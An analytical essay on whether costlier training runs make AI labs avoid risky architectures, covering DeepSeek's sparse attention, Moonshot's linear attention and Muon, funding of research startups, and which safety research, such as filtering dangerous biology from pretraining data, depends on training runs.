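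Films and AI models also differ in what it costs to serve each customer. Once a studio has made a film, another viewer costs it almost nothing, so a big hit is very profitable. Every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so a popular model brings in revenue but also costs a lot to run. This gives labs a reason to explore that studios don't have, because a new architecture that makes each answer cheaper can pay for itself even if customers notice no difference.

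Novelty also matters much more in a film than in an AI model. Rose argues that audiences crave it and tire of seeing the same cities destroyed, so a studio that only repeats itself will eventually lose customers. Most buyers of an AI model care about what it can do, how fast it is and what it costs, and few know or care whether it uses full attention. Customers won't mind if a lab uses the same architecture for ten years as long as its models keep improving, and they have no reason to prefer a new one that works no better. The pressure to explore has to come from rivals with better methods, or from researchers and managers who expect current methods to stop producing better models.

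## Which labs change their architectures and training methods

The leading language models with public designs are still transformers and still learn mainly by predicting the next token. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how closely OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 resembles models from 2024 and 2025, such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. Developers had changed how models encode word order, replaced the activation function and made attention more efficient, but Raschka asks whether they were only refining the same basic design.

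Technical reports from 2026 describe larger changes. Many of the most detailed reports come from Chinese companies that also release their models' parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their architectures, so if one of them reports no risky change, that is only weak evidence that it didn't make one.

### What has changed

| Change | Developer | Use in a large model | What a failure could spoil |
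|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Google, 2017 | Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters | The pretraining run |
| Sparse attention, in its current form | DeepSeek, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion | The pretraining run, unless the lab adds it afterward |
| Linear attention in most layers | MiniMax, 2025 | Kimi K3 | The pretraining run |
| The Muon optimizer | Keller Jordan and collaborators, 2024 | Kimi K2, with 1 trillion | The pretraining run |
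| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 2024 | o1, of undisclosed size | Post-training only |

Google researchers put mixture-of-experts layers into a language model in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and by 2021 had scaled the approach to a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token.

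The optimizer Muon came from outside the large labs' flagship projects. An optimizer is the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The standard optimizer, Adam, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Jordan and his collaborators developed it while trying to train small models as fast as possible, and Moonshot then used it to train a model with a trillion parameters.

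*Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to favorable conditions. The training software of the time happened to store a model's parameters in a way that suited Muon, though later versions don't. Moonshot's models also consist mostly of small matrices, so Muon's extra calculations take little compute. Another lab equally willing to take risks could have found that Muon needed too much compute to be practical.

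Moonshot took a larger risk with attention. *Kimi Linear*, its report on a model with 48 billion parameters, describes a hybrid that mostly uses linear attention, as MiniMax's lightning attention does. According to the report, the hybrid outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 is essentially a scaled-up version of that model. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 24 of K3's 93 layers use full attention, compared with 7 of 27 in the earlier model. The share is almost the same, although K3 is 58 times the size.

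With K3, Moonshot made much the same bet on linear attention that MiniMax had abandoned with M2. Moonshot's announcement of K3 reports that changes to the architecture, training and data together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2 (Kimi, 2026). At that rate, $100 million of computing would do what would have taken $250 million with K2's methods. The figure doesn't separate the contribution of linear attention from that of better data, and K3 still performed worse overall than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

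### How DeepSeek replaced full attention

DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, replaced the same part of the transformer over three generations of models. Its sparse attention resembles the one MiniMax later built for M3, but the small added component, the indexer, scores single tokens instead of blocks. The main attention mechanism then processes only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is 1.6% of the text at the end of a 128,000-token input. The indexer still has to score every token, but its calculations take much less compute.

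*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company added this mechanism to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus. Researchers first froze everything except the indexer, which they trained on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the existing attention. They then switched on token selection and trained the entire model on another 944 billion tokens. The two stages together used about 6% as many tokens as the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3, on which V3.1 was based.

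DeepSeek then checked whether the cheaper model was worse than its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. It performed about as well on standard benchmarks, and users who compared answers on the website ChatbotArena rated the two models almost equally. On an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the new model scored four points higher. If the results had been bad, DeepSeek could still have offered V3.1-Terminus.

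A change to the core of the architecture therefore doesn't have to be a run-level change. Sun had warned that later training can hardly alter attention patterns that form early, and MiniMax's attempts to convert models to sliding windows went badly. Models may be easier to convert to DeepSeek's indexer because it learns to find the tokens they already attend to, wherever those are, whereas a sliding window cuts off everything beyond a fixed distance. MiniMax later took a similar approach. Lai and colleagues found that a short period of full attention at the start of training improved their sparse model, and they used a similar warm-up to convert finished models.

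DeepSeek went further with each new model:

| Model | How DeepSeek introduced sparse attention | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | Added it to a finished model | 0.94 trillion with sparse attention |
| V4-Flash | Switched it on after the first trillion tokens | 32 trillion in total |
| V4.1-Flash | Used it from the start | 45 trillion in total |

V4 also compresses what it stores about earlier text, merging every four tokens into one entry in some layers and every 128 in others. For text a million tokens long, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for stored text that V3.2 needs, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek also adopted the Muon optimizer and redesigned the connections that carry information from one layer to the next.

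DeepSeek calls this architecture "bold" in its report, but it also took steps to limit the risk. It kept V3's mixture-of-experts design with minor adjustments and left another component unchanged because it had already worked in V3. "To minimize risk, we retained many preliminarily validated components and tricks", DeepSeek wrote, acknowledging that this made the architecture relatively complex. It also gave V4-Pro a longer initial period of full attention than the smaller V4-Flash. This is consistent with a lab being more careful with a more expensive run, although a larger model may also need the longer period for technical reasons.

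Training a larger model carries some risk even when a lab avoids new components. DeepSeek's training became unstable, and the company traced the sudden jumps in loss to the mixture-of-experts layers, a familiar component. It stopped the jumps with two techniques that it says it doesn't fully understand. One of them chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the model, and DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump occurred.

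For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek dropped V4's mixture of two attention designs in favor of one. It also split the model into two halves so that most of a user's prompt passes through only the first, which nearly halves the computation needed to process it. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) states that post-training involved no new algorithms and that all the important changes at that stage were in the data. A lab can take risks in one part of development and be conservative in another, so a single label for the whole company would be misleading.

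### Whether less computing makes a lab bolder

DeepSeek's example seems to support the view that labs with less computing power take more risks. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on whether such labs can keep up gives two reasons for this. A shortage of computing power pushes a lab to look for ways to use less, including risky ones. A lab whose training runs are many times larger also loses many times more when a risky run fails, so it may prefer a method that already works.

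By a rough calculation, pretraining V4-Pro would cost about $22 million, less than a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so pretraining the model, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, took about 10²⁵ operations. The dollar figure uses the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Nvidia's H800 chips.

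But a lab's caution should depend on how much it can afford to lose, and large labs can absorb a failure more easily. A wasted $22 million would be about 10% of what Z.ai, a company of roughly the same kind, spent on research compute in a year. A wasted $500 million would be less than 6% of what OpenAI spent on it in 2025. So the cost of failure alone doesn't explain why a smaller lab would be bolder.

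The pressure to save computing power is a better explanation. A rich lab can buy more chips to build a better model, but American export controls limit how many advanced chips a Chinese lab can buy at any price. A more efficient architecture may be the Chinese lab's only way to process long texts for many users. Chinese labs are also behind in the race, and models of competition between leaders and followers suggest that a follower gains more from doing something different.

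Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that labs with less computing power will innovate faster. Experiments need computing power too, especially when a lab wants to know whether a method works at scale. Some innovations, such as the transformer, save a larger share of computing in larger runs, so they help rich labs most. Rich labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI's main evidence is that OpenAI and Google, which both have far more computing power than most of their rivals, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

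This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI acknowledges that inventing these innovations may not have required much computing. Companies that employ many of the best researchers would produce many of the best ideas even if each researcher had become more cautious. Most of the examples also come from a time when training was cheap. Kaplan and colleagues, for instance, published their scaling laws in 2020, three years before GPT-4. The hypothesis predicts that a lab becomes more cautious as its training runs become more expensive, so the latest example is the most relevant.

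### What OpenAI risked with o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, when the company was already spending billions of dollars a year on research. This is strong evidence that some rich labs still explore.

OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning to train o1 is limited evidence of whether labs would put an untried architecture into a flagship's pretraining run. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already finished pretraining, which for o1 was probably GPT-4o. If the method had failed, OpenAI would have lost the computing and staff time it had put into the research, but it could have kept selling GPT-4o. DeepSeek also had a working product to fall back on when it made a major change to V3.1-Terminus by adding sparse attention.

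Several rivals copied the idea and released reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek, whose R1 appeared in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It also reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. A method that others can use within a few months is worth less to the company that invented it than to the field. OpenAI invested anyway, perhaps because even a short lead brings in customers, or because it expected to keep improving the method faster than others could copy it.

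The known risky architectural changes come mostly from labs with less computing power, but those are also the labs that describe their architectures. Richer labs can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their designs. If Google had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention last year, outsiders might not know.

### Measuring the diversity of published research

Published papers offer a broader view than a few famous models. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, started from 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI. An algorithm sorted the words in their abstracts into topics, of which the researchers kept 557. They then measured the diversity of the topics in three ways. One depends on how evenly papers are spread over the topics, and another on how different the topics are from each other. The third,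 the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two:

diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of papers on topics i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between those topics, and the sum runs over all pairs. Topics that often occur in the same papers count as close. If a field had only two topics with half the papers each and a distance of 0.8, its diversity would be 0.4. If one topic's share grew to nine papers in ten, diversity would fall to 0.14. It would fall to 0.1 if the papers stayed evenly split but the distance shrank to 0.2.

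Both this index and the measure of evenness show diversity rising strongly after 2012 and stagnating from 2017. The measure based only on distances leveled off at a different time. Other ways of selecting papers and topics gave broadly similar results, though diversity declined in some versions. The paper mostly found that diversity stopped growing, although its title suggests a narrowing.

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without authors from companies. The company papers were less diverse by every measure. They focused more on deep learning and its hardware, and less on other AI methods, health and ethics. The evidence was weaker when the researchers compared individual organizations and adjusted for how much each one published. In 12 versions of that analysis, using the two measures that consider topics' shares, companies always came out as less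 diverse, but the difference was more than twice its standard error in only three. The narrowest organizations included MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft.

Later studies also find concentration. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the terms in pairs of papers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two papers use the same terms equally often and largest when they share none. Papers in physics and mathematics remained about as different from one another as before. Computer science papers became more similar, which the study attributes to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) tracks 150 AI topics, of which 45 became more popular, 71 stayed roughly stable and 34 declined. It suggests that the dominance of deep learning may have overshadowed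 the declining topics.

Companies' influence on academics may be part of the reason. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,300 papers with public code from four areas of AI. Purely academic papers remained the most common and differed clearly from those with industry authors. Mixed teams of academics and company researchers tended to choose questions and practices closer to industry's, and their papers and code were more successful.

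These studies are a poor test of the hypothesis about training costs. Diversity stopped growing in 2017, six years before GPT-4, and most of the papers came from academics, who never pay for a frontier training run. The studies also measure the diversity of topics rather than architectures. A topic model would show great diversity if researchers used the same transformer for medicine, robotics and law, but it might group a hundred different architectures for the same chatbot under one topic. Research that companies keep secret is missing from the data.

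### Hardware that favors some ideas

Researchers may also converge on a method because it suits their equipment. Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay. In Klinger and colleagues' summary, she argues that whether researchers adopt an idea depends on the available hardware, software and data as well as its merits. Many of the central ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical at scale only in the 2010s, partly because of graphics processors developed for video games. Once deep learning worked on these chips, it attracted investment in more data and better chips, which made it harder for other methods to compete.

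The transformer benefited in the same way. A graphics processor does thousands of calculations at once, and during training a transformer can process all the tokens of a text together. An LSTM has to process them in order, which leaves much of the chip idle. Another architecture might be better in principle but perform worse on the chips that labs own.

This mechanism operates even if nobody fears failure, and it matters more in larger runs, because a small inefficiency on each chip becomes expensive when a lab uses tens of thousands of them. Labs had to do a lot of extra work to depart from standard designs in their 2026 models. V4's hybrid attention violated basic assumptions of the standard software for storing earlier text, so DeepSeek had to design its own storage system. Moonshot had to write new caching software for K3's linear attention. It also reports that an early version of K3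 did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. But even if AI makes such software cheap to write, chips will still run some calculations more efficiently than others.

At a conference in October 2025, Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, said he was sick of transformers and complained that record amounts of money and talent had made AI research narrower. He said that pressure from investors and competition among researchers push people toward safe projects, whereas he and his colleagues at Google had been free to follow their curiosity. Like Tworek, he describes a pressure to show results that would exist even if training were cheap. Jones also co-founded Sakana AI, which looks for alternatives to the transformer, so he has an interest in making this complaint as well as direct knowledge of how the transformer was invented.

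### Whether the shared recipe is simply better

Labs would also converge if they had all found the best available method. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs supports this explanation. The transformer's advantage was large and grew with scale, so a lab that went back to LSTMs today would waste money.

The case is weaker for the transformer's individual parts. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares models with 350 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens. With Muon as the optimizer, full attention reached a loss of 2.349, and a hybrid with Moonshot's linear attention reached 2.273. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, full attention would need almost twice as much computing to close that gap. Muon also lowered the loss of every architecture in the comparison. But the hybrid trained about 11% more slowly, and MiniMax's experience shows that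 a good result at this size may prove little. K3 is stronger evidence that the design can work in a very large model, though Moonshot hasn't trained an equally large version with full attention for comparison.

Labs seem to readily adopt better parts from each other once someone has shown that they work. Moonshot based K2 on DeepSeek's architecture, and Z.ai put DeepSeek's sparse attention into GLM-5 in February 2026, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. DeepSeek had tested it in V3.2 five months earlier. DeepSeek in turn adopted Muon after Moonshot had scaled it. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and Raschka reports that it uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in place of K3's 24 full-attention layers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's linear attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention.

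Such borrowing makes models more alike even though every lab keeps changing its architecture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* finds that, among seven hybrid models from 2026, the median model has a quarter of its layers able to search the whole text. This is weaker evidence that a quarter is close to the best share than it would be if the labs had reached it independently, because they read one another's reports and copying a ratio that already works saves the cost of testing others.

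Borrowing also weakens a lab's incentive to be the first to try a new method. Klinger and colleagues describe economic models in which researchers work too much on the dominant technology, because those who keep working on an alternative receive only part of the benefit. A lab that spends $30 million on a large test of a new architecture pays the whole cost if it fails, while its rivals can use the architecture for free if it succeeds and the lab publishes it. Each lab might then prefer to wait for another to run the test, even if all of them could easily afford it.

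Raschka observes that most of the changes in K3, like those in DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, make the model cheaper to run. A lab can measure these savings soon after training, and customers who give a model long tasks notice them in the price. All of these models still use next-token pretraining, and none learns continually from its users, a problem Tworek wants to work on. Nobody has published a trillion-parameter test of an architecture without any attention, so the evidence that the shared recipe is better covers only the alternatives that someone has paid to scale up.

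## Whether research startups take the risks that large labs avoid

A researcher whose employer won't fund a risky idea can leave and look for an investor who will. Llion Jones of Sakana AI and Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) both left large labs and started companies. If enough people did this, every large lab could become more cautious while the field explored as much as before. The large labs might be right to leave risky ideas to others, since they can copy or buy whatever works. But this works only if startups choose different ideas from the large labs and have enough money to find out whether those ideas work.

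### How much neolabs have raised

Investors call these companies neolabs. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, a report by Radical Ventures, which invests in several of them, defines them as startups focused on long-term technical breakthroughs, typically founded by researchers from leading companies or universities. Many raise money before they have a product.

The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese version of its report. Radical Ventures counted just over 40, with $40 billion. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites a third count of 29 neolabs with $23 billion. All three counts average between $0.8 billion and $1 billion per company, so they differ mainly in which companies they include. Leonis's broad definition covers makers of humanoid robots as well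 as Mistral, a French company that sells fairly conventional language models.

Even the largest total is small next to what the big technology companies spend. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $201.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though some of that was unrelated to AI. But neolab funding is about ten times what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025.

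### What the money is betting on

A few of the better-documented neolabs show how much their bets differ:

| Kind of bet | Neolab | What it is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture | Inception Labs | Generate a whole block of text at once and then refine it, instead of writing one token at a time |
| New learning method | Flapping Airplanes | Train models on much less data |
| New learning method | Ineffable Intelligence | Let agents learn by trial and error in simulators instead of from human text |
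| World models | World Labs, AMI | Predict how an environment will change, instead of predicting the next token |
| Familiar recipe, new field | Periodic Labs | Use language models and reinforcement learning to discover materials |
| Undisclosed | SSI | Build a safe superintelligence |

Inception's approach, known as diffusion, is the clearest example of the proposed division of labor. In Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, the firm's partners argue that large labs are unlikely to pursue diffusion because their current methods are so productive. If they are right, the labs are cautious because of their success rather than because of training costs. But the partners overstate their case, since Google DeepMind showed an experimental diffusion language model in May 2025. A large lab may be willing to try an idea in a small model but not to base its flagship model on it.

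The categories are less certain than the table suggests. Sequoia Capital, which invested in Flapping Airplanes, describes the company as searching for more data-efficient AI. Radical Ventures lists it under energy-based models, which score complete answers against a set of constraints. Rojas also mentions software that keeps a chip busy by running several kinds of work at once, which would be more an engineering improvement than a new way of learning.

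Four startups with clearly different recipes have raised between $11 billion and $15 billion, equivalent to 12% to 16% of Leonis's total. AMI, founded by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, raised $1 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*. Reuters' *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs Raises $1 Billion for Spatial Intelligence Development* (2026) reports a round of the same size, and Flapping Airplanes has raised $1.18 billion. Most of the money went to SSI, which hasn't published its method. Sutskever said in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion, but Zhidongxi's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites a PitchBook figure of $7 billion. Both ends of the range include a reported $5 billion that Nvidia has since agreed to invest in SSI.

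This is a minimum, because other neolabs also work on new recipes. Leonis's breakdown gives a rough idea of the maximum. It sorts neolabs by how expensive it is to find out whether their research works and how quickly they could then earn money from it:

| Cost of validation | Path to revenue | Neolabs | Share of capital | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slow | 60 | 60% | Superintelligence, humanoid robots, world models, drug discovery |
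| High | Fast | 24 | 30% | General language models, defense systems, large coding models |
| Low | Fast | 26 | 8% | Small models, generated images and video |
| Low | Slow | 9 | 2% | Probabilistic methods, safety research |

New recipes are probably most common in the first group, but so are robots and drugs, which a company can develop with familiar methods. New recipes would need most of that group's money to account for half of all neolab funding. A reasonable guess is that they receive a substantial minority.

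High costs haven't deterred investors, since 90% of the capital in the breakdown went to research that is expensive to validate. By contrast, Ewens and colleagues found that after cloud computing arrived, venture capital moved toward ideas that were cheap to test. The difference is partly explained by the fact that many of the investors here aren't ordinary venture funds. Nvidia has shares in 34 of the 119 companies, more than any venture capital firm, and it also profits when they buy its chips.

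An ordinary fund has more reason to worry about cost. In Leonis's example, investors value a superintelligence lab at $32 billion, and it needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If the lab is eventually worth $100 billion, today's investors make about 2.5 times their money, because later investors take part of the company. To make ten times their money, they would need the lab to be worth about $400 billion. A lab valued at $1 billion that needs only $300 million more would return about 87 times its investors' money at the same final value. So a fund that depends on a few huge successes may avoid costly research even if it expects the research to succeed.

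### How far $3 billion goes

Sutskever argued in his interview with Patel that SSI, which has raised $3 billion, trails its rivals by much less in money available for research than in total fundraising. The rivals also have to pay for engineers, salespeople, work on product features and computing to serve customers.

The $5 billion to $6 billion that Patel cited for OpenAI's experiments already excludes the cost of serving customers. It is also an annual amount, whereas SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever's remaining argument is that OpenAI splits this money among many projects.

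Whether that is enough depends on how much OpenAI spends on untried methods. Suppose SSI spreads its $3 billion over three years and spends 70% of it on computing, or $700 million a year. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, so it would match SSI by devoting about 8% of that to untried methods. OpenAI would spend $270 million, much less than SSI, if it devoted the same 3% as the cautious lab imagined earlier, and $3.6 billion, about five times as much as SSI, if it devoted the exploratory lab's 40%. Sutskever could be right, but only if OpenAI is as conservative as its critics believe.

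The same $700 million would pay for about 23 large tests a year at $30 million each. That is enough to examine a few architectures thoroughly, but not to run one large test on each of the 50 ideas Patel asked about.

SSI has since taken an investment from Nvidia that it expects to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Sutskever had said that SSI had enough computing power to demonstrate its ideas, but that building the best system takes more. Outsiders can't tell whether SSI has finished its demonstration and moved on to building, or has found that the demonstration needs more computing power than expected.

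### More companies than ideas

Having many neolabs doesn't guarantee many research directions. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and led everyone to do the same thing, so that there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Radical Ventures' list partly supports him, since it describes only six research directions among the neolabs pursuing general intelligence, and one of them, reinforcement learning, is already central to the large labs' work. Still, six is more than most large labs have visibly tried in their flagship models.

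The founders' backgrounds may also limit the variety of ideas that startups try. More than 40 founders came from Google DeepMind, exceeding the combined total from the other three frontier labs on Radical Ventures' list. People who learned the field in the same place may share opinions about what is worth trying, although they may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues.

Some investors prefer familiar methods. In *The Neolab Wild West*, written for the venture capital firm NEA, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) argue that the best opportunities are companies that specialize in one field. Such a company would collect data that nobody else has, train a model on it with reinforcement learning, and build a reliable way to check the results, such as measuring whether a molecule binds to its target. They doubt that a new architecture gives lasting protection from competitors,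 because developers of open models have reproduced every major architectural advance of the past three years. If they are right, an investor can reasonably decline to fund an architecture that would be very valuable to the field.

### Keeping the staff

A neolab that has the right idea can still lose the people who understand it. In Radical Ventures' pessimistic scenario, established companies hire away a neolab's researchers at ten times the pay before it has built a sustainable business. SSI's co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in 2025. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost one co-founder to Meta that year and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. Such departures matter more in a small company, and SSI had only 33 people listed on LinkedIn in July 2026.

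High valuations are partly a way for research startups to compete with large labs for researchers. Leonis reports that hiring a senior researcher from OpenAI or DeepMind can mean competing with a retention offer of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors valued Flapping Airplanes at $1.5 billion in January 2026, which made a 1% share worth $15 million on paper. Nine months later they valued it at $6 billion, which made a 1% share worth $60 million. The company had no product at either time, but the higher valuation let it make new employees a far better offer.

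Demand for researchers also makes starting a neolab less risky for founders. When the startups Inflection, Adept and Character struggled to continue alone, larger companies hired their leaders and many of their staff. This resembles the tolerance for early failure in Manso's contract, since founders can expect a good job even if their startup fails. Such hiring protects investors and the field less, because investors may recover little of their money and the researchers may end up back in a large lab, working on the approach they had tried to replace.

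### Milestones without revenue

Only 16 of Leonis's 119 neolabs have disclosed any revenue, and revenue explains little about their valuations. Investors valued both Mistral and the robotics company Skild at $14 billion, although Mistral's annual revenue was about $400 million and Skild's was $30 million. For the others, investors look at who the founders are, who has joined them, how much computing they have secured and how fast the valuation has risen. The last criterion is circular, because investors' past enthusiasm becomes a reason to pay more. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) found at least nine AI companies that reached a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026. Only one of them, a maker of robotic hands, was profitable.

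Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they have revenue, but clinical trials give their investors a shared measure of progress. *Seventy-Five Percent of Eight Patients* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes how Phrontline Biopharma raised nearly $40 million three weeks after presenting early results for a cancer drug. Tumors had shrunk in six of eight patients with one type of cancer. With so few patients, the true response rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. This is weak evidence, but any investor can see how weak it is and compare it with results for other drugs, which is usually impossible when a neolab reports that its internal tests went well.

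Investors can fund risky research programs at lower average cost by paying in stages and stopping programs that miss early milestones. Suppose a program costs $300 million and has a 10% chance of success. If a $20 million first stage eliminates 70% of programs without rejecting any that would have succeeded, the investor pays the remaining $280 million only 30% of the time. The average cost per program drops to $104 million, so the same money funds almost three times as many programs.

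A good result at a milestone doesn't guarantee money for the next stage. *PDS0101's Survival Number Outlived Its Own Phase 3* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a 53-person trial of a cancer vaccine combined with an existing drug. Patients survived for a median of 39.3 months, compared with 12.3 and 17.9 months for patients who received the existing drug in two other trials. The vaccine's developer nevertheless stopped a larger trial, which would have tested this properly, after enrolling 12 patients, solely because it lacked money. An architecture that looks good in small runs could also go untested at larger scale for lack of money.

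Leonis argues that an AI breakthrough can reach paying customers within months, whereas a drug takes years. Investors in neolabs may therefore need fewer intermediate milestones than investors in biotechnology companies, as long as the breakthrough itself doesn't take too long.

Nvidia's deal with SSI shows how an investor can judge a startup without public milestones. Nvidia decided to invest after SSI gave it access to its research, which Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) describes as closely guarded. But few investors have Nvidia's expertise, and Nvidia's decision gives them only indirect evidence about the research, since Nvidia may also have wanted a prominent customer. SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to Bu's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*.

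### Putting a price on a breakthrough

Investors would have to guess less if they knew what a successful idea would sell for. Alex Wang (2026), in *Put a price on research breakthroughs*, proposes setting such prices to benefit frontier labs, neolabs and investors. To take an invented example, suppose a frontier lab promises to buy any method that lets it do the same training with 20% less compute. A neolab then has a customer without having to build a product, its investors have a target, and the frontier lab pays only if the method works.

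For a lab that spends $9 billion a year on research compute, a 20% saving on all of it is worth $1.8 billion in the first year. The $300 million program with a 10% chance of success would have to sell its method for $3 billion to break even on average, so this buyer alone wouldn't justify it. The $20 million first stage lowers the break-even price to $1.04 billion, which could make the program worthwhile. But if the method helped only with final runs, which use perhaps a tenth of research compute, the saving would be just $180 million a year. A neolab might then have to sell the method to several labs, each of which would pay less for something its rivals also had.

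Selling a method is also difficult. A buyer wants to examine it before paying, but a lab that has seen how it works may be able to use it without paying, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Patents solve much of this problem for drugs but protect AI methods less well. The neolab could instead train a model on its own computers and show only the results, or both sides could hire a neutral tester. A convincing $30 million test would cost little compared with a $1 billion price, but someone would also have to pay for the tests that failed.

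A company can also buy the whole neolab, so it doesn't have to separate the idea from the people who had it. Joshi and colleagues report that the software company SAP committed more than €1 billion in May 2026 to acquire Prior Labs, which builds models for data in tables. A fixed price would reach more neolabs than occasional acquisitions do, but it would favor ideas whose benefits a buyer can measure with its existing tests. A better optimizer could qualify within months. A world model or a system that keeps learning from its users might not make transformers cheaper to train, so a neolab working on one would still need investors willing to wait without an agreed measure of progress.

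## Which safety research depends on expensive training runs

Most safety research doesn't need a place in a flagship model's training run, so the rising price of final runs should affect some kinds of safety research far more than others. When a safety method does need a place, it can be even harder to justify including than a world model, because it may not make the model cheaper or more capable.

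### What each kind of research needs

Evaluators need only a finished model, which they give tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behavior from its internal calculations, also work mostly on existing models.

Behavioral training costs more. It is a form of post-training that teaches a model, for example, to refuse harmful requests or to be honest about its mistakes. If the training fails, the lab loses the money it spent on it and goes back to the earlier version of the model.

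Some safety ideas require changing the training run itself. If a lab wants a model never to have read certain texts, it has to remove them before pretraining. It also usually has to choose before the run begins if it wants an architecture people can inspect or a training objective other than predicting the next token.

| Kind of research | Examples | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Study of a finished model | Evaluations, most interpretability | Staff time and the computing for the study |
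| Further training | Training a model to refuse requests or be honest | The extra training |
| Run-level change | Filtered pretraining data, inspectable architectures, new objectives | Up to the whole run |

Changes to the training run itself compete most directly with a proven recipe. A final run has room for only a few untested changes, and labs usually choose the ones that most improve loss or benchmark scores for a given amount of computing. A better optimizer can improve these measures, but a filter that removes dangerous text can at best leave them unchanged, and an architecture designed to be easier to inspect will probably make them worse. Someone has to justify these safety changes on other grounds, which gets harder as runs get more expensive.

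Small test runs are also less informative about safety. A tiny model learns too little about dangerous subjects for researchers to tell whether a filter has worked.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and train it further. Safeguards added after pretraining rarely survive more than a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never read the relevant material. They chose biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used a public set of fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

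Their filter first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. The researchers could either discard the rest or use a small language model to select which of them to discard. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without.

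The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but no better than chance on the strictest version of the biology test. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. The main rival method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo it quickly, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

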